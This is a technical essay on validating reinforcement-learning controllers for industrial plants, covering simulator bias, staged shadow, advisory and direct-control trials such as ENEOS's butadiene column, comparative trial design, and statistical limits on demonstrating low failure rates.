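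Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification Closed-Loop Data* (2023) demonstrates this on 10,000 measurements from a known system. A model fitted to minimise free-run error was very different from the true system, although it had the right number of terms. A model that also described the noise correctly was very close to the true system. A third method produced a resonance that the true system doesn't have, with a narrow confidence interval. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) states that direct fitting with a wrong noise model fails to recover even a linear plant from infinite data.

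In a survey, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström show that prediction-error methods, which fit the plant and the noise together, still give correct estimates in a number of cases with feedback. But the record must contain enough independent variation. Shardt and Huang, in *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, cite earlier work showing that data without set-point changes are usable only if the process has a long enough delay or the sampling is fast enough.

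Engineers can supply the variation by adding planned test signals to the controller's output. Suppose y is 0.4 °C and they add 1 point, so u is 0.6 instead of −0.4. Plant A predicts a next reading of 0.66 °C and plant B predicts 0.26 °C. If disturbances typically shift a reading by 0.5 °C, one such move can't reliably distinguish the plants, but the average over 25 moves has a standard error of 0.1 °C, which is small enough to separate predictions 0.4 °C apart. Pelckmans shows that switching the controller between two gains also makes the answer unique. Changing the set point works too, and operators may find it easier to accept.

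The test signal also allows a fairer free run. In the two-stage method that Linköping University teaches, engineers first estimate how much of the valve's movement came from the set-point changes, then fit the plant using only that part. That part doesn't depend on the disturbances, so engineers no longer mistake the controller's reactions for the valve's effects.

Physical knowledge can replace some of the testing. Anantharaman and colleagues simulated 30 runs of a heat exchanger under feedback, without test signals. They show that engineers can't identify the whole system from such data, but can identify the heat-transfer coefficient U if they know the rest of the energy balance. Two neural networks predicted new data from runs under feedback well. On data without feedback, the network that used the physical equations only as a penalty during training predicted the temperatures poorly,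 and the one with the equations built in did better. The simulated exchanger followed those equations exactly, which a real one wouldn't.

### Controllers that exploit the simulator

If a simulator overestimates the value of some actions, a controller trained on it will tend to choose them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation. A similar bias arises when engineers use the simulator to select among finished controllers. Suppose 100 candidates would all yield 92% on the plant, and the simulator's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest simulated yield will be about 94.5%, entirely by luck.

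**A separate test simulator** removes this inflation if its errors are independent of those in the first. It would then score the winning candidate at 92% on average. If the errors have a 0.5 correlation, the average is about 93.3%, so half the inflation remains. Two neural networks fitted to the same closed-loop log could easily share a wrong valve response. It is better to train on one kind of simulator and test on another, such as a physical model, and to fit the two to data from different periods.

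**Ensembles and penalties** discourage actions on which fitted models disagree or whose predicted outcomes vary widely. Feng compared such penalties on the Industrial Benchmark, using a log from a cautious controller that kept two of the three settings within a medium range. Scores nearer zero are better.

| Controller | Score on the true simulator |
|---|---|
| Existing cautious controller | −216 |
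| Trained on the models without a penalty | −436 |
| Penalty for disagreement only | −344 |
| Penalty for predicted spread only | −223 |
| Both penalties | −201 |

Training without a penalty produced a controller with roughly twice the cost of the existing one, even though the predicted rewards were averaged over several networks. An ensemble therefore gives little protection unless its disagreement lowers the reward. The disagreement-only result may be unfairly poor, because Feng defines that penalty as setting the reward to zero, which would raise the reward in a task where rewards are negative.

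Randomising the simulator's parameters stops a controller from relying on one exact version of the plant. The methanol study abruptly varied heat losses and feed purity during training to imitate heavy rain and changes in feedstock. The simulated range has to include the real plant's values. If the simulated valve effect varies between 0.08 and 0.12 and the real effect is 0.5, the controller will be robust within the simulated range but may not work on the real plant.

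Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, added errors to the temperature readings instead. Their controller switches heaters in a simulated reactor cooling loop and must keep the temperature below a limit. They trained it with errors of 1 K, chosen to make the best action as unclear as possible. In tests with errors of 4 K, the controller kept the temperature below the limit except during an initial transient, but it failed to do so when the errors were larger. Training with random errors produced a more cautious controller that used fewer heaters. Training and testing used the same simulator, so the result shows that the controller can tolerate inaccurate readings, but not that it can tolerate errors in the simulator's physics.

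### Simulated and measured results

Lademann and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. The Darmstadt heating network has two engines that produce heat and electricity, a gas boiler and two heat stores. The team built a physical simulator of the network, including the local control logic, and calibrated it with plant data. In a two-day check, the simulator's total electrical energy was off by 6% and its total gas energy by 5%. Several calibrated parameters ended at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests an error somewhere in the model or the meters.

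The researchers trained a controller on this simulator and compared it with the existing rules, first over 90 simulated days and then over three days on the real network.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, measured | Learned, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
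| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The learned controller cut costs by 18% in simulation, but on the plant it cost 4% more than the existing rules. The simulator correctly predicted the temperature shortfall under the existing rules, but the learned controller's measured shortfall was almost four times the simulated one. An owner who had validated the simulator only against the existing rules' results would have been falsely reassured.

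The real runs lasted only three days each and began from different storage temperatures, so the small difference in cost could easily be chance. The larger temperature shortfall is harder to attribute to chance, but the study doesn't isolate its cause. In both settings, the learned controller operated the plant quite differently from the rules, repeatedly switching the main heat store between charging and discharging and never using the second engine. If the calibration data came mostly from operation under the rules, the simulator had been tested least in the conditions that the learned controller created.

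Maitan and colleagues compared three controllers on their hydraulic test bench. One had fixed gains, and the other two adjusted theirs using reinforcement learning. One of these two trained only on the neural-network simulator, while the other trained first on the simulator and then on the hardware. All three had to follow a force that rose and fell by 300 newtons (N). The table gives the typical error in newtons.

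| Controller | 0.5 Hz | 1 Hz | 1.5 Hz | 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gains | 3.27 | 6.31 | 9.73 | 12.97 |
| Trained in simulation only | 5.32 | 6.76 | 10.18 | 12.97 |
| Trained further on hardware | 5.51 | 5.95 | 8.71 | 11.35 |

The simulator's prediction errors were small, at most 0.0031 on a normalised scale, yet the controller trained on it performed worse than fixed gains at three frequencies and matched them at the fourth. Further training on the hardware cut the controller's error at 2 Hz by 12%. Some of that improvement may come from the extra training rather than the hardware, since the study included no controller given the same extra training in simulation.

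### Checking the model while the plant runs

Even an accurate simulator becomes wrong when a pipe clogs or a pump wears out, and any approval based on it is then no longer justified. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (Kunze, Scheurenberg et al., 2024) describes CIVIC, a system from RWTH Aachen University that continuously checks whether a plant still behaves as its model predicts. CIVIC runs on a programmable network switch between the plant and its control computer. The switch reads sensor values and valve positions from passing messages, so it can issue a warning without waiting for a distant server.

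Researchers tried CIVIC on the tank system of a laboratory water-treatment plant, where model predictive control sets one pump and two valves to hold the water levels. When a tank is draining through a valve that is at least 80% open, its level should fall at a known rate. CIVIC subtracts the latest level from the one 20 readings earlier and labels the difference normal, warning or error, depending on the range it falls in.

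To imitate a clogged pipe, the researchers closed a hand valve by 30% for a warning and 55% for an error. They set the ranges using five runs per condition and tested on ten others. CIVIC classified every case correctly when the tank started with 7.5 litres. Starting with 6.5 litres lowered the pressure and slowed the flow. CIVIC still caught every error, but it rated 1% of normal cases and 5% of warnings too severely. In a second test, the researchers restricted the flow from the pump, and CIVIC again detected the fault reliably but mistook a few warnings for errors.

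The CIVIC team recorded the plant's messages and replayed them through the real switch. This tested the network hardware, but it was not a full hardware-in-the-loop test because a recording can't respond as a plant would. So far, CIVIC only labels messages; it doesn't stop the process or change the controller. On the column, a similar check could compare the temperature's response to each large steam-valve movement with the simulator's prediction. This check couldn't be made during the long periods when the valve hardly moves.

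## Trials on working plants

The learned controller for the Darmstadt heating network cut costs by 18% on the simulator but cost 4% more than the old rules on the real equipment. Such differences show up only on the plant, so the owner eventually has to run the candidate controller there. A cautious owner does this in stages. In *shadow operation*, the candidate receives live data and the plant stores its outputs without using them. In *advisory operation*, operators see the outputs and decide whether to apply them. The candidate moves the valves itself only after these two stages, at first for a limited period.

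ENEOS Materials tested a learned controller for its butadiene column in a simulator, then used it to advise operators, and then gave it direct control. The controller has now run part of the column for more than four years.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

Butadiene is a raw material for synthetic rubber. The Yokkaichi plant in Japan, which belonged to JSR until April 2022, distils it from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid level in the column steady, because swings can harm the product. They also had to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible to save steam. They did both by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Attempts to automate the valves with the plant's control system and with advanced process control, which uses a predictive model to adjust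 PID set points, had failed.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa users' conference that the company didn't want to replace automatic controllers that already worked well. Control Global reported his remarks in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. The team looked instead for a process that still needed frequent operator action and had useful data. The existing method was therefore manual control of an awkward task, which is probably easier to improve on than a well-tuned automatic loop. Almost everything known about the project also comes from the two companies that ran it.

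The project began in August 2020. The controller uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP, which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

| Stage | What it could reveal | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a simulator | Instability and poor trade-offs on the simulated column | Errors in the simulator |
| Engineers' review, using past and live data | Outputs that looked unstable or that nobody could explain | What the column would do in response |
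| Advisory operation for six months | The effects of the moves that operators accepted | The effects of the moves they refused |
| Direct control for 35 days, from 17 January 2022 | Closed-loop behaviour in winter | Behaviour in summer or after maintenance |
| Continued use after a maintenance shutdown | Behaviour across seasons and shutdowns | How operators would have done in the same weeks |

The accounts differ on how the team built the simulator. Yokogawa (2022) describes a model based on the plant's design information, while Control Global mentions actual plant data. This matters because engineers then checked the controller against past records, including times when the plant had problems. Those records were an independent check if the simulator came from design information alone, but if the team had fitted the simulator to them, only records left out of the fit would be independent.

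When engineers couldn't explain the controller's behaviour, or couldn't see a clear energy benefit, they sent it back for more training. This check is sensible, but it also rejects good strategies that nobody understands yet.

### What shadow operation measures

Shadow operation is good at finding practical faults, such as missing signals, wrong units, calculations that finish too late and outputs outside the valve's range. Comparing the candidate's choices with the incumbent's can also expose mistakes in the constraints on the candidate. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes regular comparisons between the learned controller and the existing rule-based one. Several times, the team found that the existing controller had taken actions that the learned one would have chosen but was not allowed to take, so they relaxed the constraints.

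Shadow operation can't test stability, because the candidate's outputs never affect the measurements it receives. Suppose that in the earlier model of the column's bottom temperature (next y = 0.9 × y + 0.5 × u), the temperature starts 1 °C above its set point, the operators respond with a gain of 1, and the candidate has a gain of 4.

| Reading | Temperature deviation in shadow (°C) | Candidate's proposed move (points) | Temperature deviation in control (°C) | Candidate's actual move (points) |
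|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −4.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −1.60 | −1.10 | +4.40 |
| 3 | 0.16 | −0.64 | 1.21 | −4.84 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −0.26 | −1.33 | +5.32 |

In shadow mode, the candidate's proposed corrections shrink toward zero because the operators are removing the error, but when the candidate controls the column, it makes the temperature swing more widely at every reading. Engineers wouldn't discover this from months of calm shadow records unless they ran the candidate on a model of the column.

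A good controller can also look bad in shadow mode. Many controllers add up past errors, as the integral part of a PID controller does. Suppose the operators leave the temperature 0.2 °C too high overnight, and at each reading the candidate lowers its proposed steam-valve position by 0.5 points per degree of error. After 60 readings, or ten hours, its proposal has fallen by 6 points. Had it been in control, its first few moves would have reduced the error and the sum would have stopped growing. Engineers call this buildup windup, and they have to reset the sum before handover or the valve will jump by 6 points.

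The live-data review at Yokkaichi included checks of whether control was stable, whether the product met its specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. If operators were still choosing the valve positions, the first two checks measured the operators' own control, and only the operators' opinions of the instructions were evidence about the controller.

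### Advice that operators filter

In the advisory stage, Yokkaichi's operators read each recommendation and typed the settings they accepted into the control system. The team could then see how the real column responded to those settings, but the results depended on both the controller's recommendations and the operators' decisions about which to accept.

That mixture can hide a dangerous controller. Suppose the candidate recommends one setting a day. Nine in ten recommendations would raise the day's yield by 0.2 points, and the tenth would lower it by 3 points. The operators refuse 80% of the bad recommendations and 10% of the good ones, and do what they would have done anyway on those days. The average change in yield is

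0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 3 = +0.10 points.

With the candidate in direct control, every recommendation takes effect, and the average change is

0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.12 points.

The same controller performs better than the operators when they filter its advice and worse when they don't. Filtering can also hide a good controller's advantage if it comes from unfamiliar moves that operators refuse.

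The owner can learn more by recording every recommendation, whether and when the operator applied it, and the reason for any refusal. A high acceptance rate is not enough to validate the controller, because the few refusals may have prevented the worst outcomes. Operators could apply a random sample of the recommendations they would otherwise refuse, provided these are within limits that everyone considers safe. This would provide the planned variation that off-policy evaluation needs and measure the effects of recommendations that are not applied in ordinary advisory operation.

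An operator can review a recommendation every 15 minutes, but may apply it a few minutes late or miss it during an upset. A controller that depends on quick corrections may therefore do worse in advisory operation than when it controls the plant directly. For the Yokkaichi column, six months of advice at the operators' usual pace of one recommendation every 15 minutes would amount to roughly 17,500 recommendations. This gave operators many chances to catch strange behaviour, but they could see the effect of a long unbroken sequence of the controller's own decisions only if they accepted every recommendation in it.

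### Thirty-five days in control

The controller took over the two valves on 17 January 2022 and ran for 840 hours, until 21 February. Rule-based limits restricted its outputs, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to normal control at any time. By Sakura's account, there was no manual takeover and no off-specification product. In its announcement at the time, Yokogawa made the slightly weaker claim that "basically, no human intervention was required".

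In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous at first because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

These calls came after six months of advisory operation, which was supposed to familiarize the operators with the controller. The operators may have refused its oddest recommendations during those months and so never seen the results. Or some moves may have arisen only once the controller was responding to the effects of its own earlier actions. Either would be a reason to treat the first weeks of direct control as a new test, even if the advisory stage went well.

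Operators who have to call a manager before stopping a controller will stop it less often than those who are free to act. The number of manual takeovers, including zero, therefore reflects the site's rules and the manager's confidence as well as the controller's performance. It would also be useful to count how often operators wanted to take over, which a plant can do by logging these calls.

The trial showed that the controller could run the real column in closed loop through five winter weeks, which earlier evidence could not have established. However, 35 days without a failure prove little about rare failures.

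### Forty per cent less steam

After a maintenance shutdown, the controller went back into service and ran for most of the following year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and the feedstock changed daily. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control, had no problems, and consistently made good product.

A footnote defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the column's total steam use. If level control accounted for a quarter of the total, a 40% saving would reduce total use by 10%. The release doesn't give the baseline dates or any adjustment for weather, feed or production rate, so the exact size of the saving is uncertain. But a 40% difference over most of a year is unlikely to be due to chance, and the controller's greater use of waste heat is a plausible cause.

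It is also unclear whether a single version of the controller produced the whole record. The 2023 release lists as a benefit that the same control model could remain in use after modifications to the plant during the shutdown. But Yokogawa's later account mentions a new version, "with even higher stability", that began operation in April 2022. If the later account is right, the 35-day trial tested one version and the year-long trial another. Staff have also been building a further model to narrow the variation in level from about ±5% of the target to about ±2%, with the current model as a fallback. Sakura's figure of more than four years without model-related problems is good evidence that the site can maintain a learned controller, but it may cover more than one version.

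Yokogawa (2025) has since announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were running at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. On 17 November 2026, the company announced that AI functions would become standard in its CENTUM production control system (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). Sales of the new version, R7.02, began two days later. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents, the control function uses models produced by FKDPP. It runs in the same hardware as the PID loops, and operators monitor it from their usual screens.

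This will make it much easier to install a learned controller, but each plant still has to train and validate its own. A buyer can reuse the sequence of tests from Yokkaichi, but the results there cover only two valves on one column, so the buyer can't assume they apply to another plant.

### Before and after

The steam comparison at Yokkaichi is a *before-and-after* design. The owner measures performance under the incumbent controller, switches to the candidate and measures again. The method is cheap and needs only one handover, but it attributes the effects of anything else that changed to the candidate. If a crew cleans the column's condenser during the switch, any benefit from the cleaning looks like better control.

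A shorter before-and-after trial leaves less time for other conditions to change but makes its result more sensitive to random fluctuation. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested a learned controller for coal-fired power stations in before-and-after trials of 1 to 1.5 hours. They had trained it on one to two years of operating records and a simulator fitted to those records. The trials were advisory, with operators adjusting the boilers according to the controller's recommendations.

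At the Nanning power station in China, they tested three loads and compared combustion efficiency with its value at the start.

| Load | Largest increase in efficiency within about an hour |
|---|---|
| 270 MW | 0.52% |
| 290 MW | 0.31% |
| 310 MW | 0.48% |

Gains of this size are worth having. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a 0.5% improvement on a 600 MW unit saves more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. But the reported gains are maximum increases, and the maximum of a fluctuating measurement tends to be above its starting value even if nothing has improved. If efficiency varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the test takes ten independent readings after the first, the highest of the ten will exceed the first by about 0.31 points on average. Comparing the mean over the last half hour with the mean over an equal period before the test would avoid this inflation.

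Other measurements support a real improvement. The carbon left in the ash, the oxygen in the flue gas and the exhaust temperature fell in every test, which is consistent with more complete combustion. Nitrogen oxides stayed roughly level. But an hour is too short to show whether the gain would last through a change of coal or a night shift. Operators may also have paid closer attention than usual because they were taking part in a test.

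### Why 840 readings can be worth 22

A longer trial helps less than it would if its readings were independent, because readings taken close together tend to be similar. If the column is using more steam than average at 10:00, it probably still is at 11:00, so the second reading adds little information about the controller's long-run average.

Suppose the correlation between readings k hours apart is ρ to the power k. For a long record of n readings, the number of independent readings that would give the same precision is approximately

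n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The trial at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours. If hourly steam readings had a correlation of 0.95 from one hour to the next, they would be worth

840 × 0.05 / 1.95 ≈ 22 independent readings,

or about one every 39 hours. (The figure of 0.95 is an illustration, not a measurement from the plant.) If steam use varied with a standard deviation of 1 tonne an hour, an analyst who treated all 840 readings as independent would report a standard error of 0.035 tonnes an hour. The correct figure would be about 0.22, six times larger. A difference of 0.1 tonnes an hour would look conclusive in the first calculation and would be well within the noise in the second.

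Recording more often doesn't help. With one reading a minute, the same trial produces 50,400 readings, but the correlation between neighbouring readings rises to about 0.9991, and the formula again gives about 22. The trial has to run for longer, or the comparison has to be designed so that slow variation cancels out.

Before the trial, engineers can estimate the correlation from the incumbent's existing log and use it to work out how long the trial needs to be. If the column's yield drifted this slowly, collecting the 198 independent readings required in the earlier non-inferiority example would take about 322 days under each controller. The formula also assumes that correlation fades steadily, but seasonal changes and fouling last far longer than 39 hours. A five-week trial in winter can't show how the controller performs in summer, however many independent readings it produces.

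### Alternating the controllers

Correlation becomes an advantage if the two controllers take turns, as it does in paired simulator runs. When the operators run the column on Monday and the candidate runs it on Tuesday, both days have nearly the same feed and fouling. If daily yield has standard deviation s and neighbouring days have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is

s × √(2 × (1 − ρ)).

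If s is 2 points and ρ is 0.8, this is 1.26 points, compared with 2.83 points for two unrelated days. The trial that needed 198 days on each controller would then need about 40.

Alternation requires a process that recovers quickly. If the candidate leaves too much impure liquid in the column on Tuesday night, Wednesday's results under the operators will suffer. The analyst can discard the first hours after each switch, but a column that takes a day to settle needs longer turns. Each handover also disturbs the process and gives operators extra work. A fixed pattern could favour one controller if a recurring task, such as cleaning a filter, always fell on its days. Randomising the order within each pair of days guards against that.

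DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested a learned cooling controller by alternating it daily with Trane's rule-based controller. The learned controller set temperatures, flows and other targets every five minutes for the chiller plants at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, homes and a clinic. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat than a typical neglected installation.

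Each trial lasted three months, or roughly 45 days per controller. The researchers excluded data from the two hours after every handover. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. Energy use was 9% lower at the university and 13% lower at the mixed-use building.

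This is the strongest design among the trials described here, which makes the result more persuasive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* accepts it as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that it consists of two field experiments, not a long-term deployment.

The cooling controller retrained every day on the latest data, and engineers fixed its software during the trial. The savings grew over time, which the researchers attribute to some combination of more data, the fixes and cooler weather. The measured 9% and 13% are therefore averages over a series of changing controllers, which is a problem for an owner who wants to approve a frozen one. They also reflect savings lost to exploration, when the controller tried uncertain actions to learn from them.

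The season also affects the savings. The trials took place between warm and cool weather, and the savings were larger at low outdoor temperatures and low loads. There was less room to improve when the chillers ran close to full capacity, so a building in a hot climate might save less over a year.

The learned controller kept temperatures and flows within their limits about as often as the existing rules did, but both sometimes crossed them. Some limits were too tight, and the team had to revise them with the facility managers, who had never needed to write them down so precisely. An acceptance test that failed a controller for crossing any limit once would have failed the existing rules too. A list of absolute limits is therefore worth checking against the existing rules' record before the trial begins.

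The team had no accurate simulator, so they checked each new prediction model another way before putting it into service. With the help of cooling experts and plant data, they listed a few dozen relationships that a sound model should reproduce. For example, at a cooling load of about 200 tons, running two chillers takes more energy than running one, but at 800 tons it takes less. They changed one action at a time in the model's input and compared the predicted change with the expected one. The average discrepancy became the main criterion for deployment. The team sometimes accepted a larger error in ordinary predictions to reduce this discrepancy, because a model that predicts well but ignores the actions is useless for choosing them.

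### Fourteen hours of baseline in a data centre

A longer and more recent trial has a weaker comparison. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China. Each unit has a fan and a cold-water valve, normally run by a PID controller. The researchers trained their controller on the centre's logs alone and ran it for more than 2,000 hours during 2024, and temperatures stayed within the limits.

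The data centre's operator allowed control of only four air-cooling units per room at first, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. Starting with some of the units limits the damage from a bad controller because the others can keep cooling the room, which isn't possible with a single column. The table gives the air-cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Controller | Period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
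|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5–6 May, 14 daytime hours | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Learned, four units | 7–9 May, 21.5 daytime hours | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Learned, six units | 23–29 September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Learned, all units | 24 hours in November (A); 55 hours from 30 October (B) | 3.4% | 4.9% |

The headline saving of 14 to 21% comes from these figures. The 2,000 hours are weaker evidence than they seem, because the PID baseline here comes from 14 hours over two neighbouring days. The percentages for September to November match a comparison with the PID results from 6 May. The researchers chose periods with similar server loads, but the result also depends on the temperature of the incoming cold water, which could well differ between May and November.

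In a second experiment, the learned controller ran four units in Room B for 14 days from 17 June, and the PID controller ran the same units for the next 14. The learned controller used proportionally less energy at every server load, and both controllers kept the cold aisles below 25 °C. The experiment still compares two consecutive periods with one switch between them, but it is more convincing than the first because the baseline is much longer and both periods fall in the same season.

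The physics also makes a large saving plausible. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 7% cuts its power by about 20%. The learned controller generally ran the fans more slowly and opened the cold-water valves slightly wider.

However, the percentages count the energy used by the air-cooling units but not the energy needed to chill and pump the water. The researchers expect wider valve openings to increase that energy only marginally, and their reward included a penalty for it. But the largest saving in Room A was only 0.9 kWh per 100 kWh used by the servers, so an equal increase in chiller and pump energy would cancel it. An acceptance test should measure all the energy use that the controller can affect.

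Zhan and colleagues also compared several controllers on a small test system with 22 servers and one cooling unit, running each for six hours at three loads. CQL, the strongest algorithm in the *NeoRL* benchmark, used little energy but did poorly at keeping the air below the limit of 22 °C. The researchers' own controller never let the air exceed that limit. The operators of a commercial data centre would not have allowed this comparison, so a small physical copy of the plant can be a useful step between a simulator and the real plant.

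### Two units side by side

A plant with two similar units can run the incumbent controller on one and the candidate on the other at the same time. Both units then operate in the same weather and with the same feedstock, and neither has to recover from a switch between controllers. However, similar units are seldom identical, which complicates the comparison.

Comparing controllers across the two server rooms would have misstated the savings. Under PID control, the cooling units used 4.4% as much energy as the servers in Room A and 6.0% in Room B. Based on the May figures, the learned controller in Room A would have appeared to use 40% less energy than the PID controller in Room B. With the rooms reversed, it would have appeared to use 18% more. The savings within each room were 17% and 14%.

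Swapping the controllers between rooms halfway through solves most of the problem. In the first half, the learned controller's figure is 2.39 percentage points lower than the PID controller's because it has the more efficient room. In the second half, it is 0.81 points higher. The average is a reduction of 0.79 points, which is also the average of the reductions within the two rooms. The difference between the rooms cancels out if it stays constant.

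Two distillation columns would need the same treatment and should also be independent of each other. If both draw steam from one boiler, a candidate controller that takes more than its share could make the incumbent's column perform worse and so appear better by comparison.

### Forecasts and measured gains

A list of past forecasts and results would be the most useful record for an owner deciding whether to begin a trial, but hardly any such record exists. If it showed that simulators typically overstated savings by half, for instance, the owner could discount the next forecast accordingly. The results from Yokkaichi, the chiller plants, the boilers and the data centre come without a forecast saving to compare them with. The engineers at Yokkaichi assessed the likely energy benefit before giving the controller control of the valves, but the accounts of the project give only the measured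 40%.

*DeepThermal* reports the prediction error of its boiler simulator in detail and shows that four other models did worse. But it doesn't give the efficiency gain that the simulator predicted for the three tests at Nanning, which would have allowed a direct check. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise finds that researchers in its field rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy actually saved. It also concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms.

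The Darmstadt heating network is the exception, but one case is not enough to calculate a discount. Recording a forecast takes little extra work, because engineers who have a simulator have usually already run the candidate on it. They only need to write down the predicted difference and its uncertainty before the trial, then publish both numbers afterwards, even if the forecast was wrong.

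## Rare conditions and the safeguards around the controller

The learned controller at Yokkaichi ran its column for 35 days without a failure. That is good evidence about ordinary winter days but very little evidence about failures that might occur once a year or once a decade. For those, an owner needs other evidence, and safeguards that limit the harm if that evidence is wrong.

### The rule of three

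Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour. The probability that it gets through T hours without failing is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

The trial at Yokkaichi ran for 840 hours without a failure. By the statistical rule of three, this rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above one per 280 hours. A controller that failed every 12 days on average, or about 31 times a year, would still have had a 5% chance of completing the trial without a failure.

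| Failure-free operation | Highest failure rate that the record leaves open |
|---|---|
| 35 days | One per 280 hours |
| One year | One per 4 months |
| Four years | One per 16 months |
| 30 years | One per 10 years |

A single failure in four years raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/T to about 4.7/T, or one failure every ten months.

These figures are limits, and the true rate may be far lower. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what to expect instead. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of a further t hours without failure, after T clean ones, is

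T / (T + t).

After 840 clean hours, this observer should give the controller a 50% chance of another 840 and a 9% chance of another year. After four clean years, the chance of one more is 80%, and the chance of ten more is 29%.

An engineer who has studied the controller may reasonably expect better, but most of the confidence then comes from prior knowledge rather than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer must essentially have believed it before the test.

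### Failure-rate targets

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems built from electrical and programmable devices, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the hourly bands from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. The last column takes the failure-free hours calculated in Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) and converts them into years.

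| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean operation needed to show that the rate is below the band's upper end |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Most process controllers don't have a SIL, because separate devices provide the safety functions. For such a controller, *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, does not accept a claimed failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about one failure per 11 years. *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000) explains that this minimum stops owners from using unrealistic claims about a controller to justify a weaker safety system. The limit from the 35-day trial is about 360 times as high as this minimum, and the limit from four years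 without a failure is still nearly nine times as high.

Ten identical columns running the same controller under the same conditions would collect 30 years of experience in three, but running plants in parallel is still too slow for the most demanding reliability targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce their first failure.

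Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't avoid long testing either. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less.

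According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software, although another part of the standard recognises that SIL 4 reliability is hard to demonstrate with such testing.

### What restarts the count

Ladkin and Littlewood accept these formulas only if the failure rate stays constant, future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, and every past failure was detected. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times the required amount. They reject the client's argument because nobody could show that the new application would produce the same distribution of inputs.

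In another of their cases, developers assured the assessors that their software didn't depend on GPS signals. Its earlier record did not include a loss of GPS, and when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

No column will meet the condition on inputs exactly. It seems more practical to list the operating conditions that matter and count the hours in each. If 1% of the feed at Yokkaichi had been of an unusual type, the 840 hours would have included about 8.4 hours with that feed. The rule of three could then not exclude a failure rate as high as one every 2.8 hours on that feed. A feedstock that the plant first buys next year would have no hours at all.

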